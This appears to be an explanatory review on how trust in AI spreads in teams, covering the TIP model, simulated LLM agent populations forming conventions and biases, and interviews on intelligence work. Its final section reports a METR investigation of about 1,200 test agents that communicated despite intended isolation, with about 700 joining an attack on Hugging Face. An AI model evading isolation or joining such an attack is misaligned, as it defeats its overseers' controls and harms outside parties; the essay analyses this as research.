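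The researchers compared the quality of the ideas with the average for people who worked alone without AI. The differences below are in standard deviations.

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 0 | +0.37 |
| Two people | +0.24 | +0.39 |

One person with AI did at least as well as two people without it. The result for two people with AI is the most informative about teams of three. If the benefits of a colleague (0.24) and AI (0.37) simply added up, the improvement for two people with AI would have been 0.61, but it was 0.39. A colleague therefore added only 0.02 for someone who already had AI, compared with 0.24 for someone who didn't.

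A manager could not have worked this out by studying two people together and then one person with AI, even with perfect measurements of both. The shortfall may have a simpler explanation than a coalition, though. Without AI, specialists in research and development tended to propose technical ideas, and commercial specialists tended to propose commercial ones. People in both groups who used AI produced more balanced proposals. The colleague and the AI therefore seem to have supplied much of the same missing knowledge, and receiving it from both adds little.

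Pairs with AI were especially likely to produce ideas ranked in the top tenth, so the averages understate what the second person contributed. A company that needs one excellent product and can discard the rest might therefore still prefer two people with AI, while a company that needs many decent proposals could have the same people work separately.

Participants spent about a day on the task, and most had little practice with the tool. Colleagues who had used it together for a year might divide the work better, or might stop checking each other's use of it. The experiment measured the quality of ideas and how people felt while working, but not whether two colleagues would trust the AI's suggestions more or less than one person would. Testing that would have required recording which suggestions each person accepted and what the other said about them.

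## Trust propagation models and simulated groups of AI agents

When people trust a colleague, their trust in an AI tends to follow the colleague's. An engineer planning a team of eight also needs to know how strong this influence is, and what happens when the colleague's opinion came from somebody else. Some researchers have written equations for how trust spreads, and others have simulated groups of many AI agents, which lets them enlarge a group without recruiting anyone.

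### How the TIP model works

The Trust Inference and Propagation (TIP) model is a mathematical model of trust in teams with several people and several robots. Guo, Yang and Shi (2023), in *Enabling Team of Teams*, believed it to be the first such model. They distinguish direct experience, which a person gets by working with a robot, from indirect experience, which a person gets through teammates who have worked with it.

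TIP describes one person's trust in one robot with two positive numbers, α and β. Good experience adds to α and bad experience adds to β. The person's expected trust, on a scale from 0 to 1, is α/(α + β). The two numbers define a beta distribution, a curve that gets narrower as their sum grows. Someone with α = 3 and β = 1 has the same expected trust (0.75) as someone with α = 30 and β = 10, but one more failure will lower the first person's expected trust far more.

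The update rules in *TIP* (2023), an earlier version of the same work, treat the two kinds of experience differently. After direct experience:

new α = old α + s × success

new β = old β + f × failure

Here s and f are how much a success and a failure matter to this person. After indirect experience, the person compares their own trust in the robot with the teammate's:

new α = old α + ŝ × trust in teammate × (teammate's trust in robot − own trust in robot)

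new β = old β + f̂ × trust in teammate × (own trust in robot − teammate's trust in robot)

Only the line with a positive difference applies, so a more favourable report raises α and a less favourable one raises β. The numbers ŝ and f̂ measure how much this person responds to reports.

Suppose the coordinator in the mountain rescue starts with α = 6 and β = 2 for the search system. The system sends a crew up the wrong gully, and her β rises by f = 4 to 6. The pilot has never used the system, but a demonstration left him with α = 3 and β = 1. His trust in the coordinator is 0.8, and his f̂ is 5. When she tells him about the gully, her trust in the system is 0.25 below his, so his β rises by 5 × 0.8 × 0.25 = 1.

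| | α | β | Trust in the search system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinator before the failure | 6 | 2 | 0.75 |
| Coordinator after the failure | 6 | 6 | 0.50 |
| Pilot before her report | 3 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Pilot after her report | 3 | 2 | 0.60 |

If the pilot's trust in the coordinator were only 0.4, his β would rise by half as much and his trust in the system would fall to 0.67. If he did not trust her at all, her report would not change his trust in the system.

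### Testing TIP with two drones

Guo and colleagues tested the TIP model with 15 pairs of people. Each pair carried out a search and detection task with two drones. TIP matched the participants' trust ratings significantly better than a version that used only direct experience.

This is weaker support than it sounds, because TIP contains everything in the simpler model plus extra terms, and the researchers judged both models on the ratings they had used to fit them. A model with more adjustable numbers usually fits such data better, even if the extra terms describe nothing real. Predicting ratings not used in the fitting would be a harder test. The later journal version, *TIP* (Guo, Yang and Shi, 2024), reports the same experiment with the same 30 people, so it does not add a second test.

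TIP's advantage over the direct-only model is also little evidence for its more specific claim, that people respond to a teammate's report in proportion to their trust in the teammate. Under the direct-only model, hearing about a drone never changes anyone's trust in it, so TIP would outperform it if people responded to reports in almost any way. Testing the specific claim would require a rival model in which reports count equally whoever makes them.

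*Trust Propagation in Multi-Operator Multi-Autonomy (MOMA) Teams* (2025) comes closer to such a test, with an experiment that compared pairs of friends with pairs of strangers. The 64 participants worked through 15 sessions of a simulated threat-detection task with two drones, one more reliable than the other. They rated their trust both in drones they had worked with and in drones they knew only through their partner.

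Trust in the drones spread between partners, whether they were friends or strangers. Friends trusted each other substantially more than strangers did, but trust in the drones did not spread significantly more between friends. Under TIP, one would expect a difference. If friends trust each other at 0.9 and strangers at 0.6, the same report should add 1.5 times as much to α or β among friends.

With only 32 pairs, the experiment may have missed a real difference. Or people may trust their friends to be loyal without thinking them good judges of drones. In that case, TIP should use a number for trust in a teammate's judgement instead of trust in the teammate. Giving friends smaller values of ŝ and f̂ could also make the model fit the result, but if researchers can choose those values after seeing the data, the model no longer predicts how friendship affects the spread of trust.

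### What a team built from pairs leaves out

TIP still models the team as a set of pairs. Each quantity in its update rules is one person's trust in one system or one teammate. The rescue team has two people and two systems, so the model needs four numbers for trust in the systems and two for the people's trust in each other. A team of four people and four systems would require 16 numbers for trust in the systems and 12 for trust between people.

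These pairs are enough to reproduce several effects that an experiment with one person and one robot cannot. Distrust can spread to someone who has never used the system, and it can stop spreading when it reaches a person whom nobody believes. The same failure can also reduce trust more in a team whose members trust one another than in one whose members don't, which fits the experiments on how human teammates influence trust in AI.

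However, the rules do not track where an opinion came from. Suppose the pilot, now at 0.60, tells the coordinator what he thinks of the search system. She is at 0.50, so his report counts as positive evidence. If she trusts him at 0.8 and her ŝ is 5, her α rises by 0.4 and her trust rises to 0.52. But he has never used the system. He formed his opinion from a demonstration and lowered it after hearing her own story, yet his report has now partly reassured her about a failure she saw herself.

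Repetition causes a similar problem. If the coordinator tells the pilot about the same gully again the next day, the pilot's trust in the system falls from 0.60 to 0.56, although nothing new has happened. It would fall by the same amount if he instead heard from a second colleague who had tested the system separately and also trusted it at 0.50, provided he trusted both colleagues equally. The pilot ought to treat a repeated report differently from an independent test, but TIP cannot represent the difference.

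TIP also implies that a second colleague who agrees with the first always has less effect. The coordinator's report lowered the pilot's trust by 0.15 and the second colleague's lowered it by 0.04, because the gap was smaller by then. People may instead dismiss one complaint but take two seriously, as under the squared rule for changing opinions described earlier. An experiment with two reporters could tell these possibilities apart.

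TIP leaves out other group effects because each rule concerns one robot at a time. When the search system fails, the pilot's trust in the route system stays the same in the model, even if he knows that the route system uses the search system's rankings. The update rules also don't cover how people act on their trust. TIP could be used to calculate how far trust in the search system would fall if two crew members agreed to disparage it, but not to explain why they formed that coalition.

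### Distributed dynamic team trust

In *Distributed dynamic team trust in human, artificial intelligence, and robot teaming*, Huang and colleagues (2020) propose a framework that covers every stakeholder in a team, including people who don't operate the machine, and treats their trust as changing over time. They object that traditional measures record only one user's trust in one machine, usually as if it were fixed.

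In TIP's update rules, the pilot's trust in the coordinator determines how much her report affects his trust in the search system. Huang and colleagues instead hold that trust between people and trust in machines affect each other. If the coordinator praises the system and it then fails the pilot, he may trust her less as well, and he may take her next warning about a quite different system less seriously.

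In *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming*, Webb and Hunt (2026) use this framework to argue that teams should manage trust during a mission. The goal is enough trust for the task at hand, and the required level also changes during the mission. A person and a robot may trust each other enough to search an empty building but not enough to decide whether to abandon the search and help a civilian. The team can then try to raise trust, or lower the requirement by giving a person more control of the robot.

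Webb and Hunt also divide trust in a teammate into capability, predictability and integrity. Each member would estimate all three from what they see and what others report. Separate estimates can describe a friend who has high integrity but little skill at judging drones, which TIP's single number cannot. Webb and Hunt apply trust management to pairs, teams and the whole system, and include commanders who are not on the mission.

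*Steps Towards Satisficing Distributed Dynamic Team Trust* (2023) tries to turn the framework into measurements that every team member, including the robots, can obtain. A robot might start by assuming that its human teammates are well-meaning, then revise that assumption if its own observations or other members' reports suggest otherwise. Distrust of a person could then spread from one robot to another. The experiment described in the paper had not yet been carried out.

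Measuring a team's trust also requires a way to combine its members' ratings. A simple average can hide differences that affect what the team does. Three people who each trust a system at 0.6 have the same average as two who trust it at 0.9 and one who does not trust it at all. If that last person is the pilot, the second team, unlike the first, will not take off, because the pilot's distrust is enough to stop the flight.

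Distributed dynamic team trust covers more of what happens in a team than TIP does, but it makes fewer definite predictions. The friends and strangers experiment could count against TIP because TIP specifies how much a report should matter. Either result would be compatible with distributed dynamic team trust, which specifies only that different kinds of trust influence one another.

### Conventions among agents who meet in pairs

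Simulations of language-model agents show that a lot can happen in a group even when its members only interact in pairs. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, used the naming game, in which two players each choose a name and succeed only if they choose the same one. Most of their populations had 24 agents, all running on the same model.

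At each step, a program picked two agents at random, and each agent chose one of ten letters. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent could see a record of its last five meetings. Its instructions were to maximise its own points, and they did not mention a wider population or identify its partner.

Each agent had an incentive to agree only with its current partner, yet populations of all four models tested settled on a single letter. For three of the models, this happened within 15 rounds. Populations of 200 agents also reached agreement in a similar number of rounds, though a round contains more meetings when there are more agents.

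Some letters won more often than others. When the agents could choose from the whole alphabet, populations always settled on A, simply because individual agents strongly preferred it from the start. But populations also developed preferences that their members did not show at first. In a game with only Q and M, agents with no history chose each letter about equally often, yet populations favoured one of them. The responses of one model, Llama 3.1 70B, show where this came from:

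| Agent's previous meetings | Chance that it chooses M next |
|---|---|
| None | 51% |
| Chose Q, partner chose M | 95% |
| Chose M, partner chose Q | 0.5% |
| Chose Q and then M, failed to match both times | 55% |
| Chose M and then Q, failed to match both times | 85% |

After one failure, an agent nearly always switches to its partner's letter. After two failures, it starts to favour M. The last two rows describe the same experience with the letters swapped. If an agent treated Q and M alike and chose M 55% of the time in the second-to-last row, it would choose M 45% of the time in the last row.

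Flint Ashery and colleagues conclude that the bias comes from interaction and is hard to deduce from isolated agents. Judging by their figures, it does not require a large group. If two of these agents play only each other and fail to match twice in this way, one is in the fourth row and the other in the fifth. The chance that both then choose M is 0.55 × 0.85, or about 47%, compared with about 7% for Q. Researchers could therefore find this bias by studying one pair over several meetings, though not by studying only one agent's first answer.

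Results from pairs are much less useful for predicting how easily a few agents can overturn a convention. After a population had settled on a letter, the researchers added agents that always chose the other one. The share needed to convert the rest of the population ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and the letter. The 2% result came from populations of 48 agents, so one such agent was enough. In one case, a Llama 3.1 population abandoned the weaker letter without any added agents.

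Earlier laboratory experiments with people found that a stubborn minority had to make up about 25% of a group to convert the rest. Researchers cannot look for such a threshold in a pair, because one stubborn agent is always half of the population. They could measure how long a partner takes to give in, but not whether one stubborn agent could convert 47 others who also keep meeting one another.

### How the result changes with group size

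Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, varied the population size while keeping the game the same. They first recorded how likely a model was to choose each of two words after every possible history. They then simulated agents that followed these probabilities, which allowed much larger populations than they could have run with the models themselves. The simulation results closely matched those of direct runs with the models.

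The researchers used pairs of words likely to reveal social biases, such as "her" and "his". Across four models and 11 word pairs, interaction sometimes strengthened the agents' initial preference, sometimes reversed it, and sometimes created one where there had been none. Populations of Qwen and Phi agents settled on "her", while GPT-4o and Llama populations settled on "his", although individual agents of all four models had started with nearly identical preferences.

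Outcomes were more predictable in larger populations. In one GPT-4o example, the favoured word won 63% of runs in the smallest population shown, then 72%, 98% and 100% as the population grew. The population size at which one word always won was two agents for one model and word pair and about 10,000 for another.

Luck explains much of the difference. In a small population, if agents happen to match on a word in the first few meetings, that word soon fills most agents' memories, and agents rarely abandon a word that works. In a large population, an agent that has matched on the weaker word soon meets others who use the stronger one. Chance advantages in different parts of the population tend to cancel out, while the small bias in how agents respond to their histories consistently favors the same word.

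Group size can also change which option wins. Individual Llama agents preferred "straight" to "gay", but populations of six or more favoured "gay". Testing the agents singly or in pairs would not have revealed this reversal.

Yet Flint and colleagues could explain the behaviour of large populations using only a rule for meetings between two agents. Let x_k be the share of agents with history k, and let P_k(i, j) be the chance that an agent with history i will have history k after meeting an agent with history j. Then x_k changes at the rate

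−x_k + Σ_i Σ_j x_i x_j P_k(i, j)

The first term counts agents that leave history k when they have another meeting, and the double sum counts those that arrive at it. Since all these changes come from meetings between two agents, the model needs no special effect for three or more. Above the threshold size, the simulations converged on the equation's predictions.

A population's behavior may be predictable from how two agents respond to each other after every possible history, but not from how a pair's game ends, because the two agents see only a small part of the range of histories that a population creates.

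Agents can also respond to a whole group at once. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) measured how likely an agent was to adopt an opinion given the share of the population that already held it. The researchers described the resulting S-shaped curve with one number for the pull of the majority and another for the agent's own bias towards one opinion. They compared populations of 20, 50, 100, 200 and 500 agents using three models.

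The curve kept its shape at every group size. The pull of the majority stayed about the same or grew slightly in larger groups, while the agents' own bias tended to shrink. The researchers conclude that larger groups may be somewhat more likely to settle on an opinion that their members would not choose alone. Because the curve is S-shaped, one more supporter has more effect when opinion is evenly divided than when almost everyone agrees. As with the squared rule, a test with a single partner could not show this.

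### Measuring coordination beyond pairs

More agents can also make a shared task harder. Before the main experiment on guessing a hidden total, Riedl ran 7,150 games with groups of three to 15 GPT-4.1 agents. Each additional agent reduced the odds of success by about 8%. At that rate, if groups of three succeeded 80% of the time, groups of 15 would succeed about 60% of the time. The decline was probably not that steady, though. Riedl chose groups of ten for the main experiment because the task appeared to be hardest at that size.

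Success alone does not show whether agents coordinated, because a group may also succeed by luck. One of Riedl's tests measures how much information the group's current error gives about its next error, then subtracts the sum of what each agent's guess gives on its own. A positive score suggests that the guesses together carry information about the next error beyond what they carry separately.

A negative score is harder to interpret because overlap in the agents' information can hide other coordination between them. Suppose ten agents all follow the same signal, and each one's guess gives the same one bit of information about the next error. If the group's current error also gives one bit, the score is 1 − 10 = −9, because the sum counts the same bit ten times.

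Riedl also compared the real games with scrambled versions. One version mixed up which agent had made which guess, which destroys any lasting division of roles. Another moved each agent's guesses forwards or backwards in time, which keeps each agent's habits but breaks the connection between what different agents did at the same moment. If a score is just as high after the shift, the agents' separate habits can explain it. Researchers could use the same comparison on records from human-AI teams, where two people may seem to respond to each other when both are following the same screen.

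### From simulated agents to people

Simulations let researchers change one thing at a time. Georganta and Ulfert compared human-AI teams of two and three, but the teams differed in more than size. Flint and colleagues could increase the group from two agents to 10,000 while keeping the model, the words and the payoffs the same. Their results are good evidence that size alone can change how a group of these agents behaves.

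These results are not evidence about how people would respond. Flint Ashery and colleagues say that they do not treat their agents as stand-ins for human participants, and they leave mixed populations of people and models to later work. All the agents in each population ran the same model, whereas the rescue team has two people and two different systems. One model needed a minority of 2% and another 67%, so it would be risky to apply either figure even to a newer model, let alone to the pilot.

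The naming game is also a game of pure coordination, in which both agents always get the same payoff, so neither ever has to give anything up for the other. The agents cannot tell their partners apart, so they cannot learn to trust a particular partner or warn others about one. These simulations therefore show how a convention spreads, but not how distrust of a particular teammate spreads.

TIP has the opposite gap, since it tracks trust in particular robots but contains no choices or payoffs. A simulation that combined the two would give each agent a payoff table and a record of whom it trusts. The National Academies committee makes a similar suggestion, that agent-based models, which simulate many individuals and their interactions, could benefit from formal descriptions of the situations agents face.

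Such a model would still need realistic settings. *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* (2026) notes that researchers typically choose settings because they look plausible or suit a theory, not because they reproduce experimental effect sizes. Choosing settings that match past experiments is an improvement, but a model that matches data from pairs can still be wrong about larger teams.

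Researchers could test TIP by measuring f̂ in pairs and using it to predict trust in a larger group. Suppose they found the value of 5 used above. If seven colleagues, each trusted at 0.8, told the pilot one after another that they trusted the search system at 0.50, TIP predicts that his trust in it would fall from 0.75 to 0.51. The prediction is the same whether all seven had used the system or six had only heard the coordinator's story. Researchers could record this prediction, then run both versions with people, telling the pilot in each case how his colleagues had formed their opinions.

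## Observations of AI in use

People who use AI at work depend on colleagues whom most experiments leave out, such as those who label a system's training data or fix the system when it breaks. Stephen Dorton, a human factors scientist, calls trust in an AI supradyadic when it depends on how other people interact with that AI. In *Supradyadic Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2022), he looked for the influence of such colleagues in 30 incidents in which intelligence professionals had gained or lost trust in an AI system.

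### Thirty incidents from intelligence work

Dorton and Samantha Harper had collected the incidents for an earlier study, *A Naturalistic Investigation of Trust, AI, and Intelligence Work* (Dorton and Harper, 2022). The 29 participants had worked in the US military and intelligence agencies. Each described one incident, except for one who described two. Dorton and Harper used the critical incident technique, in which interviewers ask about a particular event instead of general opinions. As they explain in *Trustable AI*, an early report on nine naval cases, participants first named an AI tool they had worked with, then an event or series of events that had changed their trust in it.

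Dorton later searched all 30 incidents for themes concerning other people. He found 27 interactions that had affected a participant's trust:

| When | What affected the participant's trust | Interactions |
|---|---|---|
| Before use | Whether users or experts helped to develop the AI | 10 |
| Before use | How well people labelled or selected its data | 7 |
| During use | Whether other people's findings agreed with the AI's | 4 |
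| During use | Colleagues knew too little to notice its errors | 2 |
| During use | A technical expert was there to fix problems | 1 |
| After use | Colleagues misused its results, or used them in unclear ways | 2 |
| After use | The participant had no way to send feedback to the developers | 1 |

These 27 interactions came from between 10 and 26 of the 30 incidents. Dorton does not report the exact number. The minimum is 10 because ten cases concerned users' part in development, and the maximum is 26 because one incident appears under two themes. Across the same incidents, Dorton and Harper found that the AI's performance and how well people could understand it were the most prominent factors, so other people were one influence among several.

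The counts also depend on how Dorton sorted the stories. *Evidence-Based List of Exploratory Questions for Artificial Intelligence Trust Engineering (ELATE)* (Dorton and Stanley, 2024) notes that the earlier study used independent coders and measured how much they agreed. Dorton's paper on supradyadic trust reports no such check.

### Three losses of trust

One participant's team needed a month or more to work out a figure that an AI estimated much sooner. By the time the team finished, other people had adopted the AI's figure, which was wrong. The team had to tell them to go back to their bosses and admit the mistake. A test of the participant alone with the AI could have measured the error but not the consequences of other people adopting it. The error would have caused the team much less trouble if nobody else had seen the AI's figure.

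The same participant complained that the developers knew the mathematics but did not understand what users were trying to achieve. The loss of trust in this incident therefore has two possible explanations, and the interview cannot show how much each contributed.

In another incident, analysts labelled the examples from which an AI learned. Some did this well and others badly, and the rules did not let them record how confident they were or answer "I don't know". The participant who described this lost trust in the AI. Dorton raises the objection that such cases may not count, because bad data may simply signal poor performance, which two-party models of trust already include. But someone who knows about the labelling can distrust the AI before any mistake shows up in its results.

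The third case, which Dorton and Harper describe in *Trustable AI*, took place on an aircraft carrier training off Virginia. While the watch supervisor was briefly away, a junior sailor reported a dangerous airborne threat to the officer in charge of tactical decisions. The officer nearly called the crew to battle stations before realising that the threat could not be there. The AI was set to label a contact as the most dangerous thing it could not rule out, and the sailor did not know this.

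The officer lost trust in the sailor, the supervisor and the whole section. Afterwards the sailor was afraid to make decisive calls, and the section needed nearly half the deployment to win back the officer's trust. The AI's mistake led the officer to distrust people, as one would expect if trust in machines and trust in colleagues affect each other. Testing the sailor with the system could have uncovered the misunderstanding about the setting and might have prevented the incident, but it could not have shown that the supervisor, who was out of the room, would share the blame.

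### Actions and endorsements

Dorton separates supradyadic trust from reputation, which the earlier study defined as endorsements or reviews from others. Dorton was interested in what people do with an AI, including how they develop, maintain, use and misuse it, rather than what they say about it. The difference matters because careless labelling changes the AI itself, and a colleague who misuses its results changes their consequences, whereas praise leaves the AI unchanged.

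A colleague's actions and endorsement can even have opposite effects on trust in an AI. In two of Dorton's cases, colleagues relied on an AI so heavily that they no longer knew enough to recognise its errors. Their reliance was a kind of endorsement, but it made the participants trust the AI less. In the mountain rescue, the pilot might hear the coordinator praise the search system but trust it less because he knows she has stopped checking the images.

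The case of the technical expert also supports the distinction. The participant trusted an AI partly because, with an expert nearby, "I can yell across the hallway and get answers and fixes quickly". Such access makes an AI safer to rely on, even if the AI's accuracy and reputation stay the same. The two cases about colleagues' use of the results also support the distinction, bringing the total to five clear cases out of 27.

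Most of the other cases are less clear. In the four about confirmation, the other people had reached their conclusions independently and were not interacting with the AI, so these cases do not meet Dorton's own definition. In the ten about development, participants knew whether users or experts had taken part in it. That is a fact about what people did, but someone who only hears about it afterwards may treat it much like a recommendation.

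The earlier coding has the same difficulty. One naval participant trusted a tool before using it because a trusted team already used it. Dorton and Harper counted this as reputation, although it describes what the team did. In another story, search and rescue planners could not find errors in a mapping product because they did not understand the theory behind it. Dorton and Harper counted this as an explainability problem, but it would also fit Dorton's theme of colleagues who cannot spot an AI's mistakes.

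Dorton sums up the two-party view in a formula:

T ~ f(v₁, v₂, …, vₘ)

Here T is a user's trust in an AI in a given environment, and each v is the level of a factor such as the AI's reliability. His supradyadic version adds a term h for each kind of interaction that other people have with the AI:

T ~ f(v₁, v₂, …, vₘ, h₁, h₂, …, hₙ)

Dorton calls this formula a "folk theory" and thinks it is probably still far too simple. Because he does not specify f, the formula cannot predict how much a colleague's carelessness should lower someone's trust. The TIP model can do this for a colleague's report. The formula also describes one user's trust in one AI, with everyone else included only as inputs. A researcher who prefers to study pairs could accept the longer list of inputs and keep interviewing one user at a time, as long as the interviews covered what the colleagues did. Dorton also acknowledges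 that some of his cases may concern an AI's fitness for the work rather than trust.

### What people remember and what researchers select

The participants' decisions had real consequences, which are hard to reproduce in a laboratory. Misreading a program's advice could leave someone under suspicion for half a deployment, a risk that students in an hour-long experiment don't face.

Interviews can also reveal reasons that a record of behaviour would not show. In one example that MITRE (2024) published with the ELATE list, a user spent hours a day combing through reports and used an AI less because relevant information was hard to find. A log would have shown only that use had fallen, which a researcher might have read as a loss of trust in the AI's accuracy. *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, by Everett, Claessens and colleagues, separates trust from trusting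 behaviour, as Lee and See do.

But participants were recalling events whose outcomes they already knew, and the incident on the carrier was several years old. Developers may have ignored users both when the AI failed and when it worked, but participants may be more likely to remember this when the AI failed.

The interviewers also asked only about events that had changed someone's trust. Suppose an agency has 100 AI tools, and users helped develop 50 of them. Staff come to trust 20 of those 50 and 20 of the other 50, so users' involvement makes no difference. Interviews about the 40 trusted tools would still produce 20 stories about tools that users had helped develop, and some participants might sincerely give that as the reason for their trust. To find out that users' involvement made no difference, a researcher would also have to ask about the 60 tools that staff did not come to trust.

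Dorton and Stanley selected even more narrowly for ELATE, a list of questions for AI developers. They combined eight new interviews, 29 incidents from earlier publications and 30 from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of cases in which AI harmed people. They generally kept a case from the database only if they could identify who had lost trust in which system. From these sources they drew 53 topics, four of which concern third parties at work. For example, they suggest developers consider whether people in different roles will see different results from the same AI, and whether this will confuse them or cause conflict between them.

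This selection suits a list of things that might go wrong, and Dorton and Stanley make no claim about how often each one happens. They also say their sample is neither exhaustive nor balanced across kinds of AI and work. Because the list reuses the earlier interviews, it gives Dorton's findings little independent support.

### Field research since 2025

*Systemic Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that research on trust in AI is often too narrow and would benefit from more naturalistic methods. Its case study concerns submariners, and its central idea is that trust depends on the people, the technology, the work and how these affect one another. *What's Informing Trust and Adoption?* (2026) similarly recommends studying AI adoption in defence where people use the technology.

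Systemic trust is broader than supradyadic trust because a change in the work could alter someone's trust even if every colleague behaved as before. Like distributed dynamic team trust, it is hard to test unless researchers say in advance which part of the workplace should affect trust, and whether it should raise or lower it.

A field study could run such a test in a realistic setting. A navy could give the same AI to some watch sections a few months before others, choosing the order at random. Researchers would record each sailor's trust from the start, and who used the AI and who only heard about it. The sections still waiting would show how trust between colleagues changes without the AI, and the records would include the many weeks when nothing memorable happened. The same design could compare supervisors who direct one AI agent with supervisors who direct several, to see whether a mistake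 by one agent makes supervisors check the others.

### A large group of AI agents

An incident in July 2026 involved far more agents than any of these teams. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents in a cybersecurity test at OpenAI exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

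METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reports that some agents taking a test risked failing their own tasks to produce information for the others. That resembles cooperation in the strict sense. The case is relevant to coordination and cooperation, although a test is not ordinary use. The group had no human members, so the case provides no evidence about people's trust in AI.

The case does not show what tests of pairs would have found. Part of the difference between a pair and a group this large is that the group has more chances for something rare to happen. If each agent had a 1 in 1,000 chance of starting an attack, regardless of what the others did, at least one attack would occur in about 0.2% of tests of a single pair and about 70% of tests of a group of 1,200. Testing 600 separate pairs would also produce at least one attack about 70% of the time.

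Influence between agents could explain why so many joined, but it may not have required a large group. A pair that could exchange messages might have shown the same behaviour if one agent's message is enough to draw in another, but no pair would have shown it if an agent joins only after many others have. To tell these possibilities apart, researchers would have to give the same tasks to one, two and many agents, both with and without a way to communicate.

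METR's investigators had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, and their data missed a small fraction of the activity. People also hear about incidents like this one because they are serious and a company discloses them. The Decoder reports that METR wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically, but the logs would help researchers estimate how often groups of agents misbehave only if the companies also recorded how many groups they ran without incident.
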